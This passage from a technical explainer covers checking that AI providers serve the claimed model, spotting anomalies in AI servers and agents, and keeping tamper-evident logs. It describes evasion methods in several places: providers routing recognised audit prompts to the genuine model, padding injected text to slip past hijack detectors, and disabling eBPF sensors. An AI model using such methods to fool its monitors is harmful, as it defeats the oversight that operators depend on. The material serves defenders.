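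Estimates of how much repeatable answers slow a model down still vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed its whole batch by 56 percent. Xin and colleagues measured delays of up to 10.3 times normal with the deterministic modes of two popular server programs, but only 1.04 to 1.17 times normal with their own system, which keeps the fast kernels and fixes the rules for choosing among them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels throughout and calls the overhead minimal in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

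If the provider and verifier use the same hardware and software, these kernels let the verifier check an answer by rerunning the prompt and confirming that the result is identical. A different type of GPU can still round differently, so a verifier using one needs a check that tolerates small errors.

### Repeating the calculation

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, which uses activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next.

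1. While it writes the answer, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the final layer, once for every 32 tokens.
2. It encodes their values and positions as a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes, and sends this record with the answer. The provider is now committed to those values.
3. The verifier runs the claimed model on the prompt and the finished answer, and computes the same activations.
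4. It compares the two sets and accepts the answer if the differences are small enough.

Checking an answer takes less work than producing it because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them in one pass. The provider had to produce them one at a time, which uses the GPU far less efficiently. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times as fast as generating the answers.

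The method uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. A small value often results from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and can come out as zero on one machine but not on another. The verifier first compares the exponents of the 128 values and rejects the answer if more than 38 differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the fractions and allows an average difference of up to 10 units out of 128.

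In the experiments, honest runs with different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Altering the system prompt changed at least 67, even when the alteration only told the model to praise tacos, and using a different model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false positives or false negatives. However, they chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in some of these same experiments, so this result may not hold on other machines. They also found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculation, and expect minor prompt changes or slight further training to be harder to detect. For Llama 2 13B, producing the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

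A provider can also cheat by writing the answer with a small model and then running the large one over the finished text to produce the record. The activations are genuine, but the large model did not choose the words. This can save compute because the provider can use the same fast pass as the verifier, which Karvonen and colleagues say often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as normal generation. They are therefore too optimistic when they argue that the cheat saves nothing because the provider still has to run the correct model.

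Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words directly. Many servers choose a token by giving each candidate a score, adding random noise, and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a number called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it. Take three candidates, with a temperature of 1:

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.00 | −0.30 | 1.70 |
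| dog | 1.50 | 0.22 | 1.72 |
| bird | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The verifier expects "dog". If the provider returned "cat", the gap is only 0.02, which rounding might explain. If it returned "bird", the gap is 1.42, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest machines.

On honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the method separated 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect the subtler saving of storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but like TOPLOC, it does not show what chose the tokens.

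The tests covered three models with at most 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Token-DiFR's standard score failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs. One honest server program also differed from the others by about as much as the 8-bit saving did, and the team left it out of the main baseline. An auditor therefore has to decide how much variation to accept as honest before interpreting the error rates.

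Token-DiFR requires the provider to share only the seed and its method of picking tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which would cost at most 3 cents at 3 dollars per million tokens. The verifier needs the model's weights, so outsiders can check only open models. The developer of a closed model can also use the method to find faults on its own servers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

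A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider prove the calculation while keeping the weights secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations in whole numbers and proves that the committed weights and the customer's prompt produce the answer. The verifier checks the proof with a few random tests, which a false claim would almost certainly fail, an idea similar to checking matrix products by their row sums. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider proves each layer separately so that many machines can share the work. The verifier also compares the commitment with the one for the announced model.

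Producing the proof takes a lot of computing. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is mainly about proving how a model was trained, but it also gives some of the most recent timings for proving a model's run. Proving a single pass over 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for four small models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and OPT-1.3B, and 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. These times apply only to the operations that the system covers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 7B and 2.36 seconds to check it. For comparison, the *OpenPcc* prototype could generate 128 tokens with a model of similar size in about 1.5 seconds.

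A reasonable estimate is that zkLLM would need minutes to prove an answer from a model of this size, because *zkLLMPoT*'s timings show that one proof can cover hundreds of tokens. Ong and colleagues estimated weeks for an answer of 2,000 tokens, but they assumed a separate proof for every token. Even minutes per answer is too slow for a chat service, although it might be acceptable for an occasional audit. Rewriting the calculation in whole numbers can also reduce the quality of the answers.

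*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a scheme that needs less computation but provides less certainty. The provider puts all the intermediate values into a Merkle tree, which took 5.8 milliseconds in the test, and reveals only the values along a sampled path through the model. Checking them takes 12 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it discloses the weights along that path.

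### How many answers to check

Suppose a provider sends 1 percent of requests, picked at random, to a cheaper model. An auditor checks 300 requests, also picked at random, with a method that never makes a mistake. Each has a 99 percent chance of having gone to the right model, so

probability of catching at least one substitution = 1 − 0.99^300 = 95 percent

Now suppose the provider recognises some of the checks and uses the right model for those. If r is the share that it recognises, the probability becomes

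1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^300

| Share of checks recognised | Probability of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 26% |
| All | 0% |

If the provider recognises 90 percent of the checks, the auditor would need about 3,000 to return to 95 percent, and no number would be enough if the provider recognises them all.

A provider can easily recognise a statistical test that sends the same 25 prompts ten times each. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that watches for repeated prompts and known benchmark questions, and routes them to the genuine model. An auditor who repeats the calculation can avoid this problem by checking answers that the provider has already given to ordinary customers. In *INTELLECT-2*, each computer commits to its work before its operator can know which answers the project will check, so the operator has to produce all of them honestly.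 Token-DiFR loses this advantage when the auditor lacks the seed and has to send special requests at temperature zero, because the provider can use the genuine model for those requests alone.

The calculation also assumes that the check never flags a genuine answer. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms, as many as the real substitutions in the example. An auditor who acted on the first alarm would accuse 95 percent of honest providers. For this reason, DiFR bases its verdict on combined evidence from many tokens. False alarms also make a very small rate of substitution hard to prove with any imperfect method. Larger rates are much easier to detect. If the provider replaced 20 percent of answers, the rate at which the statistical test did no better than chance, 14 perfect checks of individual answers would have a 96 percent chance of finding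 at least one substitution.

### Comparison with attestation

| Method | What the customer must trust | Who needs the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The reference answers, and equal treatment of test prompts | Whoever produces the reference answers | Less than a dollar per audit in 2024 |
| Repeating the calculation | The verifier, its copy of the model and its thresholds | The provider and the verifier | One fast pass over each checked answer |
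| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the link between commitment and model | The provider | About a minute or more per proof |
| Attestation | The chip makers, the measured software and the reference values | The provider | Usually a few percent of speed on a busy server |

Cai and colleagues consider attestation the most robust of the options they examined. On one H100 GPU, they measured a 2.9 percent loss of output with 64 simultaneous requests and a 15.4 percent loss with a single request. Unlike a spot check, attestation can cover every request if the signed evidence includes the hash of the weights. But the provider has to install the hardware and agree to offer the evidence, while a customer can run a statistical test without the provider's agreement.

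A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker, but as with attestation, someone must still vouch that the weights it identifies are those of the advertised model. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with access can do that. A customer who trusts neither can only compare the current answers with earlier ones. This can show that something changed, but not whether the developer replaced the model or adjusted a setting.

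## How are anomalies in operation detected without too many false alarms?

A simple form of anomaly detection is to compare a model's current answers with earlier ones. Operators can also monitor a running server's temperature and memory errors, the programs it starts, and the connections it opens. For each kind of telemetry, they record a baseline of normal behavior and look for departures from it. Some anomalies are harmless. For example, a product launch can double traffic overnight, and an engineer repairing a server at three in the morning may do things that nobody does during the day.

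### Ten attacks in a million requests

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of one million requests are attacks, and a detector catches 90 percent of attacks while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of harmless requests. It produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Engineers call the share of alerts that are real the precision:

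precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half its alerts to be real, this detector could wrongly flag at most nine harmless requests in the million. Showing that the rate is that low would require testing the detector on more than 300,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

Published tests tend to understate the share of alerts that would be false in real use, because they contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples in eleven evaluations. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates the effect for a detector of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in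 text that a model will read. When there were nine harmless inputs for every injection, 89 percent of the detector's alerts were correct, but at the same setting only 7 percent would be correct if there were 999.

### What an operator can watch

The baseline, and the ways around it, depend on which part of the system the operator watches.

| Level | Baseline | What shifts it | What a careful attacker can keep unchanged |
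|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Power, temperature and memory errors on GPUs doing the same work | Failing memory, overheating, an intruder's own computing | All of these, if he only copies data |
| Processes and system calls | The programs a server starts and the calls they make | A command shell, newly installed malware | The list of programs, by working inside an approved one |
| Network and DNS | Approved destinations and usual volumes | Data going to a new address, strange name lookups | The destinations, by hiding data in permitted traffic |
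| Requests and answers | Usual length, language, topic and timing | New users, a faulty setting, automated probing | The pattern of each account, by using many accounts |
| Activations | Internal values on harmless requests | Requests that resemble known misuse | The values a monitor checks, if he finds the right wording |
| Agent's actions | The tools, files and addresses a task needs | Reading login keys, contacting an unknown address | The actions, by corrupting only the content of the work |

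### GPU errors, power and temperature

NVIDIA's GPUs report many faults through numbered codes called XID errors. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of running a cluster of 504 GPUs, lists the response to each code. Code 79 means that the machine has lost contact with a GPU, and the operator has to reboot the machine. Code 94 means that the GPU has contained a memory error, and the operator only has to restart the program. The operator needs no baseline to interpret these codes, but a GPU can make arithmetic errors without producing a code.

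Power and temperature are harder to interpret because they change with the work. One solution is to compare each GPU with others doing the same job:

z = (reading − average of the other GPUs) / standard deviation of the other GPUs

If seven GPUs draw an average of 600 watts with a standard deviation of 10, and the eighth draws 660, its z-score is 6 and it is worth investigating. If all eight rise to 660 together, the cause is probably a heavier job.

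*eACGM* (2025) is a simple case of measuring distance from a learned distribution. It learns several clusters of normal readings and flags readings that fit none of them. Its accuracy was 65 percent when the researchers made several programs compete for the same GPUs, and 85 percent on simulated faults in the communication between GPUs. An accuracy of 65 percent is too low to justify taking expensive hardware out of service.

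*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from Falcon, a system that predicts GPU failures at ByteDance. Falcon combines comparisons between GPUs with error counts and other telemetry, and learns from past repair tickets what precedes each type of fault. It issues an alert only when several recent scores exceed a threshold, then suppresses repeat alerts about the same GPU for a time.

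In a test on past data from 313 GPUs, Falcon predicted 80 percent of overheating faults, and 63 percent of its overheating warnings were correct. It predicted only 42 percent of failures of the mechanism that replaces bad rows of memory with spare ones, and 61 percent of those warnings were correct. When a single high score was enough to trigger a warning, Falcon predicted 69 percent of these failures, but only 29 percent of the warnings were correct.

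ByteDance then ran a version of Falcon for memory-replacement failures on more than 10,000 GPUs for a month. The company tuned it to avoid false alerts, because staff have to move work off the machine and test it after each one. Engineers confirmed 40 of the 50 alerts it raised. Ten false alerts a month is a small burden for a fleet of that size. But the company keeps the total number of failures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many Falcon missed.

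### Programs, system calls and connections

The simplest detector is an allowlist, which raises an alert for any action not on the list. An inference server might need to start only its own worker processes and connect only to the weight storage, the key service and the gateway. Opening a command shell or contacting any other address would then raise an alert. An allowlist needs no training data, but any legitimate action the operator forgot to list will trigger a false alarm each time it happens.

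MITRE's framework uses allowlists for new processes and outgoing connections. It also compares the type and frequency of each process's system calls (requests to the kernel) with a learned profile. As an option, Spina and colleagues add the content of queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Intruders can smuggle data out in the names they look up, which is called DNS tunnelling. Each name can carry roughly 150 bytes of hidden data, so sending out a 100-gigabyte model would take more than 600 million queries, which any volume limit should catch, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single query.

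An allowlist also cannot stop data from leaving over a connection the server needs. For example, a compromised model server could hide stolen data in its ordinary answers. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their process and connection monitors do not read the content of permitted traffic, and that an intruder who keeps to the expected profile will not trigger them.

Some attacks consist of ordinary events in an unusual order. A sequence model learns from past logs how likely each event is after the ones before it, and scores new events by how surprising they are:

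surprise = −log2(probability of the event, given the earlier events)

An event with a probability of one half scores 1. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,024 to an administrator switching off logging immediately after logging in, that event scores 10. An attacker can lower their scores by copying the order in which administrators normally do things.

A general language model can also read the log and judge it directly. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B identified 45 of 51 anomalous scenarios in security logs, while two established monitoring tools, Wazuh and OpenSearch, identified 16 and 13. OpenSearch raised no false alarms, and the paper reports that the language models did not raise substantially more than the other tools. The scenarios were prepared, and a live log would contain far more harmless events for each attack. An attacker can also write text into some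 log fields, such as a file name, to try to mislead a language model that reads them.

### Requests, answers and activations

An unchanged model can become less accurate when its users change. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) cites bowel-imaging systems that missed more growths when the hospital or the lighting changed. An operator rarely knows the right answer to a live request, so the monitor checks whether the inputs still resemble earlier ones.

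The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single quantity, such as the length of prompts. For every length, it compares the share of prompts up to that length in two periods, and takes the largest difference:

D = largest value of |share in the baseline − share now|

If 80 percent of last month's prompts had at most 1,000 tokens and only 65 percent of this week's do, D is at least 0.15. With 1,000 prompts from each period, chance alone would produce a D above 0.06 only 5 percent of the time, so the shift is probably real. With a million prompts from each period, that threshold falls to 0.002. A busy service would then get alerts about changes too small to matter, so its operator should also set a minimum size for D.

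A test that compares each week only with the week before can miss a slow change. If the share of long prompts grows by one percentage point a week, it will have grown by 26 points after half a year without any sudden jump. Comparing each week with an older baseline as well reveals the trend. It also helps against an attacker who increases traffic gradually so that it becomes part of an updating baseline.

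There is little evidence on how well drift tests work in live AI services. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues propose a framework but report no new measurements, and MITRE's draft relies on outside tools to detect model drift. A shift also doesn't prove that the model's answers have become worse. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for each input that could cause trouble, because a harmful request may be spread over several inputs. For example, some models that refuse a harmful text will comply if a particular picture accompanies it.

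The operator can also look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + … + b

With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and b equal to −0.6, the score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5. If the threshold is zero, the probe flags the request. This takes very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and signs of deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text. A probe learns from examples, so it may miss a new kind of misuse. As with any other detector, its false alarms can also outnumber its correct flags when misuse is rare.

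### The actions of an agent

Prompt injection is especially dangerous for agents because they can act on the instructions they read. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, but the agent instead reads the computer's login keys and contacts an outside address. If hidden text in the ticket caused this, every software measurement would stay the same, as with the instruction hidden in a grant application. Only the text in the model's working memory would differ, and that text changes with every request, so nobody can publish a reference value for it. An image altered to mislead a model leaves the measurements unchanged for the same reason. Spina and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as an attack that infrastructure attestation cannot detect.

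A hijacked agent's next actions may still reveal the attack. Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors on AgentDrift, 12,536 computer-generated records of agents using tools. A small neural network that read the sequence of tool calls caught 68 percent of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the others. If 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, about a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

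Hiding the names of all the tools, as if every one were new to the detector, raised the false-alarm rate to 74 percent. Hiding some names at random during training kept the rate between 5 and 7 percent. This easy fix is useful because companies often add tools to their agents.

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on a second collection, AgentDojo. A monitor called AlignmentCheck needs no such training because it uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's goal. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it caught 87 to 88 percent of attacks in both collections. It wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless sessions in AgentDojo but 31 percent of the negative examples in AgentDrift, many of which are deliberately difficult. An operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic rather than rely on a published one.

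Uber also uses language models as judges in ADR, which monitors AI agents on more than 7,200 of the company's computers and processes over 10,000 sessions a day. A sensor reconstructs each session from the agent's local records, including the user's request, the agent's stated reasoning and its tool calls. A cheap language model screens every session, and a more thorough model investigates the suspicious sessions and can read a tool's source code and look up company policy.

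On a benchmark that Uber's team built from its own telemetry, ADR caught 67 percent of 42 attacks and flagged none of 260 harmless tasks. That result does not rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which would produce about 100 false alerts a day at Uber's volume. A detector with that rate would still have a 7 percent chance of flagging none of the 260 tasks. On AgentDojo, ADR caught every attack and raised three false alarms in 93 tasks.

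In live use at Uber, ADR found hundreds of credentials that had accidentally leaked outside the company's network. Uber used these findings to build a filter that blocks such leaks, and 97.2 percent of the filter's detections were correct. Because credentials often have a recognisable format, this figure is weak evidence of how often ADR is right when it reports a hijacked agent.

### Requiring a second signal

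An operator can reduce false alerts by investigating only requests that two detectors flag. In the earlier example, the first detector left 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose a second detector also catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests. If the two detectors make mistakes independently, about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones remain, so the operator misses about one more attack but investigates about 990 fewer false alerts.

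Real detectors seldom make their mistakes independently, because a harmless request that looks suspicious to one often looks suspicious to another. What matters is how the second detector treats the requests that have already fooled the first:

false alerts = harmless requests × f × (share of the first detector's false alerts that the second also flags)

If that share is 30 percent instead of 1 percent, 300 false alerts remain instead of 10.

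According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), false alarms in production usually come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. Its simulation includes an engineer who responds to an emergency by requesting special access and running commands on production machines. This produces 20 to 70 events across six telemetry sources, so a rule that requires anomalies in several sources could still flag the engineer. A sudden rush of users on a model server can likewise raise GPU power, memory use and network traffic together.

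A single change to an attack can also help it evade several detectors. Three of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can influence. When the team added 1,200 characters to the malicious text, the share of attacks caught fell from 68 percent to zero for the sequence detector, from 77 to 3 percent for a simpler statistical detector, and from 80 to 53 percent for one that also read the content. The team did not check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

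It helps to choose signals with different causes, such as an agent's tool calls and the amount of data leaving the building. The operator should then measure how often both signals raise false alarms at the same time, rather than multiply their separate false-alarm rates.

Another option is to check only the requests that could do serious harm, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests for fraud. Suppose all 10 attacks are among the 10,000 requests that ask for customer records. If the original detector examines only those, it still produces 9 true alerts but only about 10 false ones. However, it would miss an attacker who finds a harmful request outside that group.

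### AEGIS: attesting what an agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) applies the idea of an allowlist to agents on scientific computing clusters. Its system, AEGIS, is unrelated to ByteDance's GPU arithmetic checker of the same name. It addresses the threat of an agent that has a legitimate user's credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. Such an agent can pass every identity check and send data out through its encrypted connection to a language model, because the cluster has to permit that connection.

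In AEGIS, each job gets a signed profile of what its agent may do. The profile lists permitted files, tools and network addresses, limits how much data the agent may send, and specifies whether it may share data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive one from the task description. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

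While the job runs, AEGIS repeats this cycle:

1. An eBPF program in the kernel records six kinds of system call, including those that open files, connect to the network and start programs.
2. Every second, a monitoring program on the machine signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also looks for one agent reading a file that another has recently written, which could be a hidden channel between them.
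4. If it finds a violation, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends it or ends it, depending on the severity.

The team built four attacks. Three planted malicious instructions, one in a shared data file, one in a temporary folder used by several people's jobs, and one in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, two hijacked agents worked together to get data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after about half a second. This delay mainly reflects the reporting interval, because the team launched the attacks midway through a one-second period. With reports every 10 seconds, the delay rose to 5 seconds. Between 50 and 519 bytes got out before detection, which is little data but enough for a password or an encryption key.

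In a separate test on recorded attacks, AEGIS again detected all four. Monitoring the network for leaks, auditing file access, and strictly isolating the job each detected two, and analysing each agent's behaviour separately detected none. Switching off any one of AEGIS's four specialised checks let one attack through, and a profile that restricted only file paths detected no attacks. AEGIS is described as defining what is allowed instead of recognising known attacks, but one of the four checks searches for known patterns of malicious instructions, and without it AEGIS missed the compromised tool.

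AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, some of them designed to come close to the limits. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 7 percent of harmless actions, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no alerts in a test of this size. With a 7 percent false-alarm rate, an agent that performs 1,000 harmless actions a day would trigger about 70 false alerts daily. The team has not reported a trial with real users, whose work is likely to include steps missing from the profile.

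The verifier used about 0.04 percent of the processor's time at the one-second setting. Recording the system calls adds more overhead, and a test that only read files ran 28 percent slower with it. Ordinary jobs would slow down much less. In simulations with ten agents, the overhead ranged from 0.3 percent for jobs that mostly calculate to 3.9 percent for jobs that mostly read and write data.

Li, Niu and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the profile. Anything the profile permits does not count as a violation, so they want a person to review profiles wherever security matters most. A hijacked agent can also do harm within its task, for example by putting a false conclusion in a report it is supposed to write. AEGIS would find no violation, because the agent would still open the right files and use the right tools.

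### When the kernel supplies false telemetry

AEGIS assumes that the kernel and its own monitoring program are sound. Many other sensors make the same assumption because they use eBPF to observe system calls from inside the kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can detach such a sensor, change its code in memory, or remove their own actions from its output. The monitoring program then puts a valid signature on an incomplete record. An AEGIS summary that lists no forbidden actions looks the same whether the agent took none or the sensor had stopped recording.

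Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, reports that testers at his company, Invary, carried out malicious activity undetected after the eBPF program that logged system calls was silently disabled. Linux checks an eBPF program when it loads, and a developer can sign its file, but neither step reveals a later change in memory. He warns that the danger is greater when an AI system acts on the telemetry automatically, because it may respond to false data with great confidence before anyone checks the data. The article gives no detection rates for the kernel checks that Invary sells.

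Attesting the sensor means collecting evidence about the program that produces the telemetry and accepting the program's reports only while that evidence is good. At start-up, the machine measures the sensor and its settings and releases the key for signing telemetry only to the approved version. During operation, a separate tool re-measures the kernel and checks that the sensor's code is intact and still attached to the right system calls.

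The operator can also open a decoy file at random times and confirm that the event appears in the telemetry. This catches a sensor that is running but no longer records anything. It would not catch an attacker who hides only their own actions, and that attacker can exploit the gaps between kernel checks.

Measurements taken outside the machine are harder for an attacker to falsify. If the server reports that it sent 2 gigabytes in an hour and the network switch counted 80, the operator has good reason to investigate, even if every signature on the server's telemetry is valid.

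## How are events logged and correlated into a record that can be trusted?

If a server reports 2 gigabytes of traffic and a network switch counts 80, the two records conflict only if they cover the same machine and the same hour. This can be hard to establish because the GPU driver, the operating system, the inference server and the agent each write a separate log in a different format. To investigate one wrong answer, an engineer has to find the few lines in each log that relate to it.

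### What to record about a request

An operator can make this search much easier by writing one record per request that contains, or points to, everything else.

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Start and end time | What else happened at that moment? |
| Request identifier | Which lines in other logs belong to this request? |
| Hashes of the weights and tokenizer | Which model answered? |
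| Hash of the configuration | Which system prompt and guardrail settings applied? |
| Machine, GPU and process | Where did the model run? |
| Latest attestation result, with its time | Had the machine passed, and how long before? |
| Tool calls | What did the agent do? |
| Errors and alerts | Did any component report a problem? |

A log entry for an agent's action needs more than one identifier. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, which a hash of its weights can identify, from the agent, which is the model with a particular system prompt and set of tools. One agent may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, so the record also needs a credential for the process and a token showing which person or company authorised the work. Few organisations could record all of this. According to figures cited in the paper, 45.6 percent run their agents on shared keys,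 and a log of a shared key's use cannot show which agent used it.

The full text of prompts and answers would be useful too, but it is often private. The operator can store a hash of the text instead, which lets a customer who kept a copy prove what the text was. Short prompts need a random value added before hashing, because otherwise anyone who reads the log could hash likely prompts until one matched.

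### Joining the records

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring tools support, provides a standard way to connect the logs. The first component to handle a request gives it a random 16-byte trace identifier, which travels with the request. Each component records its own step, called a span, together with the trace identifier and the identifier of the span that started it. Searching for one trace identifier produces a tree of spans, which might contain an agent's run, the two calls it made to a model and the database query in between.

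OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for the fields in these spans. For example, gen_ai.request.model holds the name of the model the customer requested, and gen_ai.response.model holds the name of the model that answered. Other fields hold token counts and tool call identifiers. But a model's name does not identify its weights, so an operator who wants hashes and attestation results in the same record has to add fields for them.

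GPU errors are harder to connect because the driver handles calculations rather than requests, and its error messages contain no trace identifier. The engineer has to match errors to requests by machine, GPU number and time. Since a server processes requests in batches, one error may match dozens of requests.

Matching events by time works only if the machines' clocks agree. Servers usually synchronise their clocks over the network to within milliseconds, but a machine that has lost synchronisation can drift by a second or more each day. Suppose a GPU error causes a restart 21 seconds later, which a different machine logs. If the clock on the GPU's machine is 30 seconds fast, the error appears to come 9 seconds after the restart. Spans keep the steps of a request in order even when clocks disagree, because each span identifies the step before it. For other events, it helps if the central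 log also records when it received each message.

Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample of 1 percent is enough to show that a service has become slower, but it will probably not include a request that a customer complains about. The short record therefore has to cover every request, even if the operator samples the detailed traces.

### Tracing a fault

Consider an invented case in which a shop uses an AI agent to answer questions about orders. Forty worker processes, each with its own GPU, share the traffic equally. Normally 0.5 percent of the agent's database lookups fail. One afternoon the logs contain these entries:

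| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:50 | Verifier | Machine 17 passes |
| 14:02:10 | GPU driver | Machine 17, GPU 3: contained memory error |
| 14:02:31 | Host | Machine 17 restarts worker 3 |
| 14:03:05 | Inference server | Worker 3 loads weights 7f2 and configuration c41 |
| 14:03:40 | Agent | Request 8842, worker 3: lookup fails, agent answers anyway |
| 14:03:50 | Verifier | Machine 17 passes |
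| 14:20:00 | Monitoring | Alert: 2 percent of lookups are failing |

The alert shows only the failure rate for the whole service. The engineer groups the lookups by worker and finds that 60 percent of those from worker 3 fail, while the other 39 workers are normal. This explains the alert, since a 60 percent failure rate on one fortieth of the traffic adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate.

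The request records show that all forty workers have the same weights hash, 7f2, so the memory error did not cause any worker to load damaged weights. But worker 3 has configuration c41, and the others have 9ab. The start-up entry shows that worker 3 loaded c41 after the restart, and the host's log links the restart to the GPU error. The worker had read an old settings file from the machine's own disk. Its system prompt described the previous layout of the order database, so the agent's lookups failed and it made up answers.

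An engineer with only the GPU log would probably have replaced the GPU and left the old file in place for the next restart. Attestation did not catch the old file because the shop had changed its settings that morning without removing the old hash from its list of approved values. The verdict was the same before and after the fault, but the configuration hash was different, so the log needs to keep the measurements as well as the verdict.

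### Detecting changes to the log

Engineers investigating a fault usually trust their company's own logs, but an auditor has less reason to, as does the company itself after an intruder takes over an administrator's account. A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. It combines each new record with a running hash, called the head, just as a TPM extends a register, so changing any record changes every head after it. Someone who controls the whole log can still alter a record and recompute the later heads, or delete the most recent records and present an earlier head as the latest, so someone outside that person's control has to keep a copy of the head.

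A chain is also slow to check. To prove that one early record belongs to a chain of a million, the operator has to supply all the later records, or at least their hashes. At one kilobyte per record, that could mean sending nearly a gigabyte.

A Merkle tree like the one for hashing weights, but built from records, solves this problem. Take a log of eight records with hashes H1 to H8. An auditor who has record 3 and the root needs only three more hashes from the operator: H4, H12 (which combines H1 and H2) and H5678. The auditor hashes record 3 to get H3 and computes:

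H34 = hash(H3 followed by H4)
H1234 = hash(H12 followed by H34)
root = hash(H1234 followed by H5678)

If the result matches the root that the auditor already holds, record 3 is in the log. The three hashes form an inclusion proof. Each additional hash doubles the number of records a proof can cover, so a log of one million records (about 2^20) needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log of a billion records would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

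A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since the auditor last looked. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four records. That root was H1234. When the log reaches eight records, the operator sends H5678, and the auditor checks that

hash(saved root followed by H5678) = new root

If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four records, the equation would not hold. Proofs for logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but no more than 21 for a million records.

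These proofs protect a record only once someone other than the operator holds a root that covers it. An operator who publishes a root every midnight can rewrite the day's records before midnight. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show different versions to different auditors. Both versions would pass every consistency check, and the auditors would discover the fraud only by comparing their roots.

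### Missing and false entries

A Merkle tree cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. One remedy is to give each customer a signed receipt with the answer. If the operator leaves the request out of the log, a customer with a receipt can ask for an inclusion proof, which the operator cannot produce. Numbering requests at the gateway also helps, because a missing request leaves a gap in the sequence. Neither method covers an action that an agent takes on its own through a channel that no component logs.

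The tree also can't detect records that were false when written. If a compromised server logs the hash of the approved weights while running other weights, the log will preserve the false hash, and every proof about it will succeed. As with telemetry, the defence is to take records from a source the attacker doesn't control, or to attest the software that writes them.

### Delivering attestation results

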